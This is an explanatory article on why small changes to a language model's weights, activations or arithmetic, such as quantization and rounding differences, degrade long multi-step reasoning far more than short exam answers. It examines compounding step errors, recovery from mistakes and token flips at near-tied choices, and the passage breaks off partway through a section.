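# Why multi-step reasoning tasks amplify small perturbations to model internals

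## What is being disturbed, and what a multi-step task is

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers, called weights, and on temporary numbers, called activations, which it computes from the weights and the text while it runs. Engineers alter these numbers after training, for example to fit the model into less memory, correct a fact, remove dangerous knowledge, or make the model refuse certain requests. The changes are often small, and the altered model usually scores about as well as the original on short questions, but it often scores worse on long problems whose steps build on earlier ones.

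Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, is a typical case. Each weight normally takes up 16 bits of memory. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) cut this to 4 bits with GPTQ, a widely used method, and compared the test scores. Accuracy went from 61.38% to 61.36% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but fell from 30.2% to 19.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems that the model works out in writing. With the same altered weights, retention (the perturbed model's score divided by the original's) was therefore almost 100% on the exam and about 66% on the mathematics.

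### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B). Every layer adds two things to it. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position by itself. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

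$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

The running vector $h$ is called the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts it into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The software then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text as input.

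Attention uses three further vectors. Each position has a key and a value, and the newest position also has a query. The match between the query and each earlier key determines how much of that position's information flows into the current one (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Earlier keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

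### Written steps and layers

A multi-step task is a problem whose answer depends on a series of intermediate results, with later results calculated from earlier ones. Suppose a baker sells 3 trays of 12 rolls at 50 cents a roll and pays 6 dollars for flour. To find the profit, we calculate the number of rolls (36), then the revenue (18 dollars), then subtract the price of the flour to get 12 dollars. An error in the first figure makes the other two wrong. Models usually write down such intermediate results before answering, and this written reasoning is called the chain of thought.

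Chaining also happens within the computation of a single token. Ferrando and colleagues expand the computation of a two-layer transformer into separate paths, including one in which the second attention layer operates on the output of the first. A model can thus combine two facts in its layers and answer with one word. But the number of layers is fixed, and a one-letter answer passes through all of them, as does each token of a written step. Error that builds up from layer to layer therefore affects both MMLU and MATH-500, so it cannot by itself explain the gap between them.

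Disturbances also pass between written steps differently than they do between layers. A small disturbance in one layer causes a small disturbance in the next, but it changes the text only if it makes the model pick a different token.

Six tests recur in the research on this subject.

| Test | What it asks | What counts as correct | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | One letter out of four | Mostly recall; often no written steps |
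| TriviaQA | General-knowledge questions | A short name or phrase | Usually one act of recall |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | One letter out of four | Several, written or unwritten |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic in words | The final number | About two to eight |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics, easy to hard | The final expression | From a few to many |
| AIME | A harder competition, 30 problems a year | An integer from 0 to 999 | Many |

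A model that guesses will get a quarter of the MMLU and GPQA questions right and almost none of the AIME problems. On the three mathematics tests, only the final answer counts, even if much of the working is correct. The length of the working varies widely. *KVarN* (Muller, Bich and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, wrote about 3,900 tokens per problem on MATH-500 and 12,500 on the 2024 AIME. Token counts are only a rough measure of the number of steps, since one step may take a line or a page.

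### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is any change to a model's weights, activations or arithmetic made for a purpose other than changing the ability being tested. For example, removing a model's knowledge of virology is a perturbation if the test is algebra, but not if the test is virology, because the removal is then meant to change the result.

**Rounding differences** arise without anyone changing the model. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 0.0027 are added together first and then added to 1, the result rounds up to 1.0078. If they are added to 1 one at a time, each sum rounds back down to 1. The order of addition depends on the type and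 number of chips and on how many questions they process together. Yuan and colleagues ran one 7-billion-weight reasoning model under twelve such settings with greedy decoding. In BF16, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or nearly three of the 30 problems, compared with zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

**Quantization** stores or computes a model's numbers with fewer bits. With $b$ bits there are $2^b$ available levels. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, define the step between levels as the range of the numbers divided by $2^b - 1$. With an offset to accommodate negative numbers, the procedure is

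$$s = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^b - 1}, \qquad q = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w - w_{\min}}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{w} = w_{\min} + s\,q.$$

Storing the four weights −0.70, −0.12, 0.25 and 0.70 in 3 bits each allows eight levels, so the step between levels is 1.4/7 = 0.2. The stored integers are 0, 3, 5 and 7, and the model computes with −0.70, −0.10, 0.30 and 0.70. No error can exceed half a step, which is 0.1 here. In practice, each small group of weights has its own step size, so that one extreme weight does not increase the step size for all the others. Liu and colleagues used groups of 128 in their experiments. The same procedure works on activations and on the key-value cache.

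GPTQ, the method in the Llama example, improves on plain rounding (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022, *GPTQ*). It rounds a layer's weights a few at a time and, after each rounding, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the error. The aim is to keep the layer's output on a small sample of text as close as possible to the original output, which does not directly address whether the model still gets long calculations right.

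**Pruning** removes individual weights, by setting them to zero, or takes out whole layers.

The remaining kinds of perturbation are meant to change the model's behaviour. **Model editing** changes selected weights to replace a stored fact, such as the name of a head of government. **Unlearning** changes a model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, usually through further training. **Steering** leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs, $h_\ell \rightarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction associated with some behaviour and $\alpha$ sets the strength. **Fine-tuning for safety** continues training on examples of refusals and preferred answers, and can shift every weight slightly. Results from quantization may not carry over to these four methods, because they push the model in a chosen direction and rounding error does not.

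### Three routes to later steps

A perturbation can reach the later steps of a chain through the weights, through the cache and through the text.

A change to the weights is the simplest case. The altered weight is used to compute every token, so the same disturbance recurs at each step. A steering vector that stays on has the same effect.

Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, note that even a tiny numerical discrepancy in a stored key or value stays in the cache and enters every later step. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) treats the rounding error on a stored key as a one-off that is at most half a rounding step, never changes, and matters only as far as later tokens attend to that position. Muller and colleagues describe how errors accumulate across layers. Attention over a rounded cache gives a slightly wrong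 output, the next layer computes its keys and values from that output, and rounding then adds a fresh error to them. These two accounts of rounding are compatible, because one concerns the error from rounding a single entry and the other concerns the error already in the entry before it was rounded.

A perturbation affects later steps through the text only when it makes the model pick a different token from the original, which is called a token flip. The new token stays in the text, and everything after it depends on it. Replacing "so" with "thus" may change little, but if the flip replaces one digit with another, the rest of the calculation starts from a wrong number.

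*Mix-Quant* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) partly separates these routes. A model first processes the prompt in one pass, which fills the cache, and then writes its answer token by token. Reducing precision to 4 bits in only the first phase disturbs the cached prompt but leaves the arithmetic of the writing phase intact. Qwen3-8B scored 67.8% on the 2025 AIME at full precision, 66.7% with only the prompt phase in 4 bits, and 55.3% with both phases in 4 bits, so almost all of the loss came from the writing phase.

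An AIME prompt is only a paragraph long, however, so there was little cached material to damage. On five tests with long documents or long interactions, a larger model, Gemma-4-26B, showed a much more even split between damage from the prompt and damage from the writing. It averaged 63.8 at full precision, 60.2 with only the prompt in 4 bits, 59.9 with only the writing in 4 bits, and 53.3 with both. When prompts are long, errors in the cache can evidently lower scores about as much as errors during writing. The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage during writing came from token flips, because errors can act through all three routes in that phase.

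### Divergence and degradation

Divergence means the perturbed model writes different text from the original, whether or not the answer changes, while degradation means it gives fewer correct answers on average. A model can diverge without degrading, since two models can write different text and be equally good. The fall in the MATH-500 score is degradation. The swings Yuan and colleagues measured are better evidence of divergence, because the text changed with the hardware and the score moved up as well as down.

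Averages can conceal a good deal of divergence. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, counted the answers that moved from right to wrong or from wrong to right after 8-bit and 4-bit quantization. On GSM8K it was 12–30% of them, on TriviaQA 2–4%. Movements in opposite directions cancel in the score. (Dutta and colleagues call these changes "flips" too, but they are changes of a whole answer, and one such change may follow from a single token flip or from hundreds.)

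Researchers often report two measures that are easier to compute and need no questions. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower values are better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each actual next token, so a model that gives every actual next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Dutta and colleagues point out that perplexity has the same weakness as average accuracy, because gains on some tokens can offset losses on others.

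KL divergence compares the perturbed model with the original directly. Suppose that at one position in a text the original gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the perturbed model gives it $q_i$. The divergence at that position is

$$D = \sum_{i} p_i\,(\ln p_i - \ln q_i),$$

where $i$ runs over the vocabulary, and the figure that researchers report is the average of $D$ over all positions. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities agree everywhere. Its size says little about any single choice of token. If two candidates stand at 55% and 45% and a perturbation reverses them, the KL divergence at that position is 0.02 and the greedy choice changes. If they stand at 98% and 2% and move to 90% and 10%, it is 0.05 and the choice stays the same.

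Both measures are normally taken while the models process the same fixed text, so a token flip never affects what comes next. They therefore miss the effects of flipped tokens on later text, which can continue for longest on multi-step tasks. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, distinguishes three stages: the probabilities shift, some tokens change, and some answers change as a result. The last stage does not follow from the others in any simple way. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B by two methods that produced the same KL divergence on GSM8K (0.10) and nearly the same rate of token flips, but one version lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

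### Four explanations

There are four main candidate explanations for why the multi-step score falls so much further. The first is that errors compound, so a slightly lower chance of getting each step right becomes a much lower chance of getting all of them right. The second is that small changes flip choices between tokens with nearly equal scores, and a long answer contains many such choices. The third is that reasoning relies on particular layers and weights that are easier to damage than those behind simple recall. The fourth, a sceptical one, is that tests such as MMLU and MATH-500 differ so much in format, difficulty and scoring that equal damage to a model would lower their scores by different amounts.

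## The first explanation: small errors multiply over many steps

Suppose a problem takes $n$ steps, the model gets each step right with probability $p$ regardless of the earlier steps, and it never corrects a mistake. The final answer is right only if every step is right, so the probability of success is $S = p^n$.

If a perturbation lowers step accuracy from $p$ to $p'$, retention on the whole problem is $(p'/p)^n$, which means that the loss on a single step counts once for every step. Differentiating $S$ gives

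$$\frac{dS}{S} = n\,\frac{dp}{p},$$

so a 1% relative fall in $p$ costs about $n$% of the success rate. The approximation works while the total loss is small: the exact loss is 9.6% at ten steps and 39.5% at fifty.

A fall in step accuracy from 0.999 to 0.995 has these effects:

| Steps | Success before | Success after | Fall in points | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.4 | 99.6% |
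| 10 | 99.0% | 95.1% | 3.9 | 96.1% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 60.6% | 29.9 | 67.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.7% | 36.1 | 1.8% |

This perturbation would cause about four extra mistakes on a one-step test of 1,000 questions, few enough to be mistaken for chance, but its effect would be obvious on a 100-step test.

The same formula gives the longest task that a model can finish at a chosen success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set $p^H = s$ and take logarithms of both sides, which gives

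$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a success rate of one half, $H$ is 693 steps at $p = 0.999$ and 138 steps at $p = 0.995$. When $p$ is close to 1, $\ln p$ is close to $-(1-p)$, so $H$ is roughly $0.693/(1-p)$, and five times the error rate cuts $H$ to about a fifth. The same drop of 0.4 percentage points matters much less at lower accuracy. From 0.950 to 0.946, it shortens $H$ only from 13.5 steps to 12.5. Sinha and colleagues use the formula to argue that small gains in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. By the same formula, a perturbation that slightly lowers step accuracy can greatly shorten them.

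The argument first became well known in 2023, when Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used it in a debate to claim that models which write one token at a time were doomed on long outputs. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) restates the reasoning: with a 1% chance of error per token, a text of 100 tokens is correct only 37% of the time. The prediction was wrong. Models now routinely solve problems in thousands of tokens, because most tokens are not steps that can ruin an answer, models correct some of their mistakes, and step accuracy has risen. The explanation here needs only the weaker claim that a longer chain magnifies a *fall* in step accuracy.

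### Step accuracy along a run

Sinha and colleagues tested whether $p$ stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and reported the new running total, without writing any reasoning. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion weights, and three sizes of Gemma3, from 4 to 27 billion, with 100 runs each.

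All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy per step were constant, it would have to be about 0.955 to produce that result, well below its accuracy on the first turn.

Accuracy over many steps depends a good deal on the kind of step. When Sinha and colleagues tested lookup and addition separately, with no running total to keep, the models were nearly perfect at both over long runs. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models from the same Qwen3 family can keep a written counter that rises by one at each step, where the running sum fails. Testing operations in isolation can thus overestimate their accuracy inside a chain.

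To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so the length of the text alone caused some of the drop. This drop was smaller in larger models, and models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, and larger size did not help with this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it occurs because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a string of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely.

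Self-conditioning does not directly affect $p^n$. If one mistake ruins the answer, later mistakes make no difference, and $p$ should be the step accuracy measured after a correct history. Self-conditioning matters when the model could still have corrected the mistake.

Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, measured both kinds of accuracy. Their tasks were chains of calls to software tools, in which the number returned by one call determined which tool to use next. On six-step tasks, Llama-3.1-8B made 57.2% of its calls correctly when the researchers supplied a correct history, and 17.9% when it worked from its own. Most of this gap arises because a call based on a wrong number gives another wrong number. The researchers therefore rescored the calls, giving credit whenever the model continued correctly from the number it had. Llama's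 accuracy was still 15% lower, in relative terms, after a mistake than after a correct history, and ALLaM-2-7B's was 32% lower. The intervals around both figures are wide, but neither includes zero.

Ordinary long answers show a similar effect. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how much of a model's earlier text was correct. Errors in that text made later statements less accurate, and the correctness of the whole text had about twice the effect of the correctness of the last ten statements alone. Later statements were also less accurate when the text was longer, even if the share of errors stayed the same.

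Models trained to reason at length before answering may be less vulnerable. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 in thinking mode was just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier total was wrong. However, the software had removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their old totals, whereas solving a mathematics problem requires using earlier results. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed failed attempts in the context of 11 models on 8 reasoning tasks, and performance fell by 10–20%. The new attempts tended to contain errors with a similar structure, and telling a model that the earlier attempt was wrong did not fully remove the effect. Qwen3's resistance to earlier errors is therefore unlikely to extend to mistakes inside a single chain of thought.

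Reasoning at length greatly increases the number of steps a model can complete. When Sinha and colleagues asked for a whole list of additions in one turn, GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude-4 Sonnet completed 432. If $p^n$ held, those lengths would imply one unrepaired error in about 9,750 steps for GPT-5 and one in about 1,900 for Claude-4 Sonnet. A perturbation that raised a model's error rate from the first figure to the second would cut the length of the tasks it can complete to about a fifth, and a test of a thousand single steps would almost certainly not reveal the change.

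### What recovery changes

Recovery, meaning that a model notices and repairs an earlier mistake within the same chain, breaks the other assumption behind $p^n$. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, allow for it with a model of three states. A run is clean while it carries no error, contaminated while it carries an error that the model could still repair, and failed once repair is impossible. At each step a clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability $r$, fails with probability $b$, and otherwise stays contaminated. Every run starts clean. If $c_t$, $x_t$ and $f_t$ are the shares of runs that are clean, contaminated and failed after $t$ steps, then

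$$c_{t+1} = (1-q)\,c_t + r\,x_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = q\,c_t + (1-r-b)\,x_t, \qquad f_{t+1} = f_t + b\,x_t.$$

With the illustrative values that Wang and colleagues use ($q = 0.03$, $r = 0.25$ and $b = 0.05$), 97% of runs are clean and 3% are contaminated after one step. In the second step, 3% of the clean runs become contaminated, while 25% of the contaminated runs recover and 5% fail. The result is 94.8% clean, 5.0% contaminated and 0.15% failed. After 100 steps, 58% of runs are clean, compared with fewer than 5% if contaminated runs never recover ($r = 0$).

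Survival depends so heavily on $r$ because a contaminated run can end in only two ways, repair or failure, and the share that ends in failure is $b/(b+r)$. This share is 100% when $r$ is zero and one in six when $r$ is 0.25. Fatal errors then arrive at a rate of roughly

$$q \times \frac{b}{b+r} = 0.03 \times \frac{1}{6} = 0.005$$

per step instead of 0.03. Over 100 steps this gives $0.995^{100}$, or about 0.61, close to the exact 58%. The product formula thus survives in an approximate form if $1-p$ stands for the rate of errors that the model never repairs.

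A perturbation can do harm by raising $q$ or by lowering $r$, and the two look very different on short tests. The table gives the percentage of runs that are clean after 1, 10 and 100 steps, with $b$ fixed at 0.05.

| Model | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ($q = 0.03$, $r = 0.25$) | 97.0 | 88.1 | 58.0 |
| More errors ($q = 0.06$, $r = 0.25$) | 94.0 | 78.2 | 36.1 |
| Less recovery ($q = 0.03$, $r = 0.10$) | 97.0 | 81.6 | 36.1 |
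| Both ($q = 0.06$, $r = 0.10$) | 94.0 | 67.2 | 15.9 |

Doubling the error rate and cutting recovery from 0.25 to 0.10 do equal damage over 100 steps. But lower recovery doesn't affect a one-step test, because there is no earlier error to repair. A perturbation could therefore, in principle, leave every individual skill intact and still make long chains of reasoning fail.

There is good evidence that $r$ is above zero. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that every model tested recovered from some of the errors planted in its reasoning, including models whose makers had not advertised any training for self-correction. On MATH-500, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B recovered about as often as QwQ 32B Preview, a model built for reasoning.

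Whether perturbations lower $r$ is harder to establish. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) sorts the failed answers of reasoning models by cause, first in 16-bit arithmetic and then under three aggressive quantization methods. The overthinking category, in which the model reaches the correct solution somewhere in its chain but does not commit to it, grew under all three methods. In the three-state model, such a run moves from clean to contaminated without a calculation error, because the reasoning model mishandles its own checking. Perturbations can evidently damage the checking as well as the steps, and a test of single steps would also miss damage to the checking.

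Scoring rules can also completely hide a model's recovery from errors. In the tool-calling tasks of Noorain and colleagues, the correct later values depended on constants that the models never saw. After one wrong call, a model had about one chance in 100,000 of returning to the expected number, so a model that repaired a fifth of its mistakes would have scored the same as one that repaired none. GSM8K and MATH-500 do not have this problem, because a model that notices a mistake can recalculate from the question.

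In agents, meaning models that act over many turns using tools, recovery looks weak. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The errors usually entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. These figures do not measure $r$, because the sample left out every run that an agent had rescued. Wang and colleagues also cite results for SWE-agent, a coding system, in which GPT-4's edits to a program eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that drop may occur because harder edits are more likely to fail each time.

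### Uneven steps and derailed runs

Critics of the product formula point out that real errors depend on one another. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares ten models' success rates on short and long agent tasks. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. If a long task amounts to four short ones, the formula predicts a success rate of $0.758^4$, or 33.0%, on the long tasks, but the model completed only 22.2% of them. The paper attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, since an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it.

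That account is incomplete. For a given average step accuracy, errors that cluster in the same runs leave *more* runs free of error, which pushes success above $p^n$. Success falls below $p^n$ only if the model becomes less accurate even in runs that have gone well so far, or repairs fewer of its mistakes as tasks get longer. Qwen3 30B is also not typical. The ten models averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, well above the 34% given by $0.763^4$. Real success rates can therefore be higher or lower than the formula predicts.

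Another objection is that error rates can differ greatly between steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) had models play two puzzles, one move per request, with the winning strategy in the prompt. In the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every move. In Checkers Jumping, where the player swaps two rows of pieces, it was almost perfect on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. The difficult moves differed between models.

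Such concentrated errors make success drop sharply as puzzles get longer. With several attempts at each move and a vote among them, o4-mini solved 76% of Checkers Jumping puzzles with 11 pieces a side, which take 143 moves, but only 16% with 12 a side, which take 168. If every move had been equally risky, success would have fallen only to about 72%. Voting works when errors are random. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes its use in a chain of 196 dependent tool calls that compute MD5, a scrambling function in which any error spoils the result. Voting fails when the model makes the same mistake at every attempt. In Checkers Jumping, letting the model work out eight moves ahead, so that it could notice and revise a bad move, raised success with 12 pieces a side to 56%.

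*Beyond Exponential Decay* makes a related point about tokens. It proposes that a small number $k$ of key tokens carry most of the risk, and replaces $p^n$ with

$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates on key tokens and on the rest. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the others go wrong once in 100,000 times. The answer is correct 81% of the time. With a 1% error rate on every token it would almost never be correct. The length of an answer is therefore a poor substitute for $n$, and the harm from a perturbation depends on whether it reaches the key tokens.

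Studies of agents also describe failures that look more like derailment than a gradual loss of accuracy. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, calls independent compounding of errors "a useful null model" but concludes that real runs tend to either go well or fail catastrophically. One example is Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a loop from which it rarely escapes, with no clear link to how full its context is. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 3,100 agent runs, using tasks lengthened in stages. Success rates held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply as the tasks got longer.

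The formula $p^n$ gives the proportion of runs without an error but not how bad the other runs become, so a split between good and disastrous runs does not by itself contradict it. The three-state model produces such a split whenever $r$ is small. The sharp drop is stronger evidence against the formula, because $p^n$ falls fastest over the first steps and then flattens out. A curve that holds steady and then collapses means that later steps are riskier than earlier ones, or that mistakes become harder to undo. Wang, Bai and colleagues favour the second explanation and blame early planning errors, which later actions build on.

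### What the formula still gets right

One part of the argument needs no assumption of independence. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning*, write the probability that every step succeeds as

$$P(\text{all steps right}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n,$$

where $p_k$ is the accuracy of step $k$ given that all earlier steps were right. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds however unequal or dependent the steps are. If a perturbation lowers each $p_k$ a little, the relative losses multiply. The formula $p^n$ is the special case in which all the factors are equal.

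This explanation is less reliable as a description of average scores, as data on AI agents show. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, the tasks an agent completes half the time would be 3.1 times as long as those it completes 80% of the time, since $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.8 = 3.1$. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a ratio of 4 to 6. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), in which Toby Ord proposed the constant risk, gives the two lengths for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as 59 and 15 minutes. Ord has since concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on.

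*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that such data cannot settle the matter, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose step accuracy is 0.999 on half the tasks and 0.95 on the other half. Average success is 79% at ten steps and 46% at a hundred. The apparent risk per step falls from 2.3% over the first ten steps to 0.6% over the next ninety, even though the risk within each task stays constant. Benchmarks also mix easy and hard tasks, so fitting one value of $p$ to the average score can mislead even if every problem obeys the formula.

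The formula also gives the accuracy each step must lose. Llama-3.1-8B kept 99.97% of its MMLU score after 4-bit quantization, but only about 66% of its MATH-500 score. If each mathematical step also kept 99.97% of its accuracy, the MATH-500 loss would take about 1,300 steps to build up. The true fall on MMLU could be somewhat larger than the measured one by chance, but even a fall of 0.3 points would require 86 steps. With a more plausible 20 steps per solution, each step must have lost about 2% of its accuracy, more than sixty times the measured loss on MMLU. Multiplication can turn a 2% loss per step into a 34% loss overall, but it does not explain why a step of written mathematics loses so much more accuracy than an exam question.

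## The second explanation: small changes flip close choices between words

Writing out a solution to a competition problem also takes thousands of choices between tokens, while a one-letter exam answer takes only one. At most of these choices one token is much more probable than the rest, but at some the top two are nearly tied, and a small perturbation can reverse their order. According to the second explanation, some of these reversals lead to worse reasoning.

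### The flip condition

A change to a model's weights or activations shifts all the logits a little. Under greedy decoding, let $a$ be the token that the original model picks and $b$ any other token, and write $\Delta z$ for the amount by which the perturbation changes a logit. Then $b$ overtakes $a$ exactly when

$$\Delta z(b) - \Delta z(a) > z(a) - z(b).$$

The right side is the original gap between the two tokens, which is the logit margin if $b$ was in second place. The left side is how much the perturbation favours $b$ over $a$. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that, except for exact ties, the chosen token changes if and only if at least one rival satisfies this inequality. The proof only rearranges terms, but it shows that a perturbation's direction matters more than its size. For example, adding 5 to every logit leaves the gaps between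 tokens, and therefore the chosen token, unchanged.

Suppose a model is solving the baker's problem and can begin its next sentence with "So", which has a logit of 12.40, or "Then", which has a logit of 12.37. A perturbation lowers the first logit by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.03. This combined shift of 0.04 exceeds the original margin of 0.03, so the model now writes "Then". A few tokens later, it has to give the product of 3 and 12. If "36" has a logit of 18 and the next most likely token has a logit of 11, the same perturbation doesn't change the choice. The model still writes "36", but it generates the rest of its solution from a slightly different text.

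Yuan and colleagues report two BF16 runs on the same question that diverged at one word. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Under softmax, the margin between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it was 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. Neighbouring BF16 values between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, rounding one of them to the next value up or down would have been enough to remove the margin.

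Longer answers have more tokens that can flip. If a share $f$ of tokens is close enough to flip, an answer of $N$ tokens stays the same with a probability of about $(1-f)^N$. With $f$ at 0.35%, a one-letter answer changes once in about 290 questions, a 256-token answer changes 59% of the time, and a 4,000-token chain of thought almost always changes. The formula has the same form as $p^n$, but it gives the probability that the wording stays the same, and most changes of wording are not mistakes.

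Close choices are also the most sensitive under sampling, although there is no sharp threshold because every token already has some chance of appearing. With two candidates, a small shift $\delta$ in the margin changes the leading token's probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\delta/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, the number that divides the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 0.6, a shift of 0.1 changes an even choice by about 4 percentage points and a 99-to-1 choice by less than 0.2 points.

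### What rounding does to the text

Rounding differences are the smallest perturbation studied in detail. Du and colleagues ran the same models on the same chip in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, with greedy decoding and at most 256 tokens per answer. Rounding errors in FP16 are about one-eighth as large as in BF16.

In five of the six models tested (1 to 7 billion weights), the two formats produced different text on 49–82% of GSM8K prompts. The sixth, a Qwen-based reasoning model whose layers produce invalid numbers in FP16, produced different text on every prompt. When both copies of one model ran in 32-bit arithmetic, every text matched.

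Du and colleagues then looked for what distinguishes the prompts that diverge. They ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on 100 GSM8K problems in both formats and compared its internal states. For the 59 problems that diverged, they compared the states at the first token that differed. For the other 41, they used a random position.

| Average at the measured position | Text diverged | Text stayed the same |
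|---|---|---|
| Difference between the formats in the last layer | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Logit margin | 0.04 | 5.73 |

The error in the layers was, if anything, slightly larger where the text stayed the same. But the margin between the two leading tokens was about 150 times larger there, at 5.73 compared with 0.04 where the text diverged. A typical logit moved by 0.026 between the two formats, which could flip the smaller margin but was far too little to flip the larger one. In half of the diverging problems, the two leading tokens had exactly the same BF16 score.

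At the vulnerable positions, the token the model outputs also takes the lead late in the network. Du and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers, to see which token ranked first at each layer. Just before the last layer, the token that was eventually output already ranked first in 90% of the problems that stayed the same, but in only 39% of those that diverged.

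An intervention supports the idea that small margins make flips possible. The researchers recomputed the last matrix multiplication in 32 bits only at the roughly 1% of steps where the margin was below 0.001. The share of identical answers rose from 41% to 63%. Recomputing it at every step took much longer and raised the share to only 60%, apparently because this introduced new differences at positions that had not been at risk of flipping. Some flips also depended on small errors in the key-value cache, since 25 of the 59 disappeared when the model reprocessed the whole text in one pass.

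These results do not carry over directly to heavy quantization. When Du and colleagues rounded every large matrix in TinyLlama to an 8-bit format, 90% of answers differed from the BF16 version. Computing the final multiplication more precisely restored only one answer in a hundred, because the errors from the layers were already too large to correct at that step. The flip condition still holds, since it follows from algebra, but the shifts are larger and can overturn wider margins.

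### Long chains and unstable scores

Reasoning models are especially sensitive to rounding because their answers are long and contain many close choices. Du and colleagues found 1.7 times as many steps with tiny margins in models tuned for reasoning as in ordinary models of the same size. Yuan and colleagues found that the top two tokens in reasoning models often have almost the same probability.

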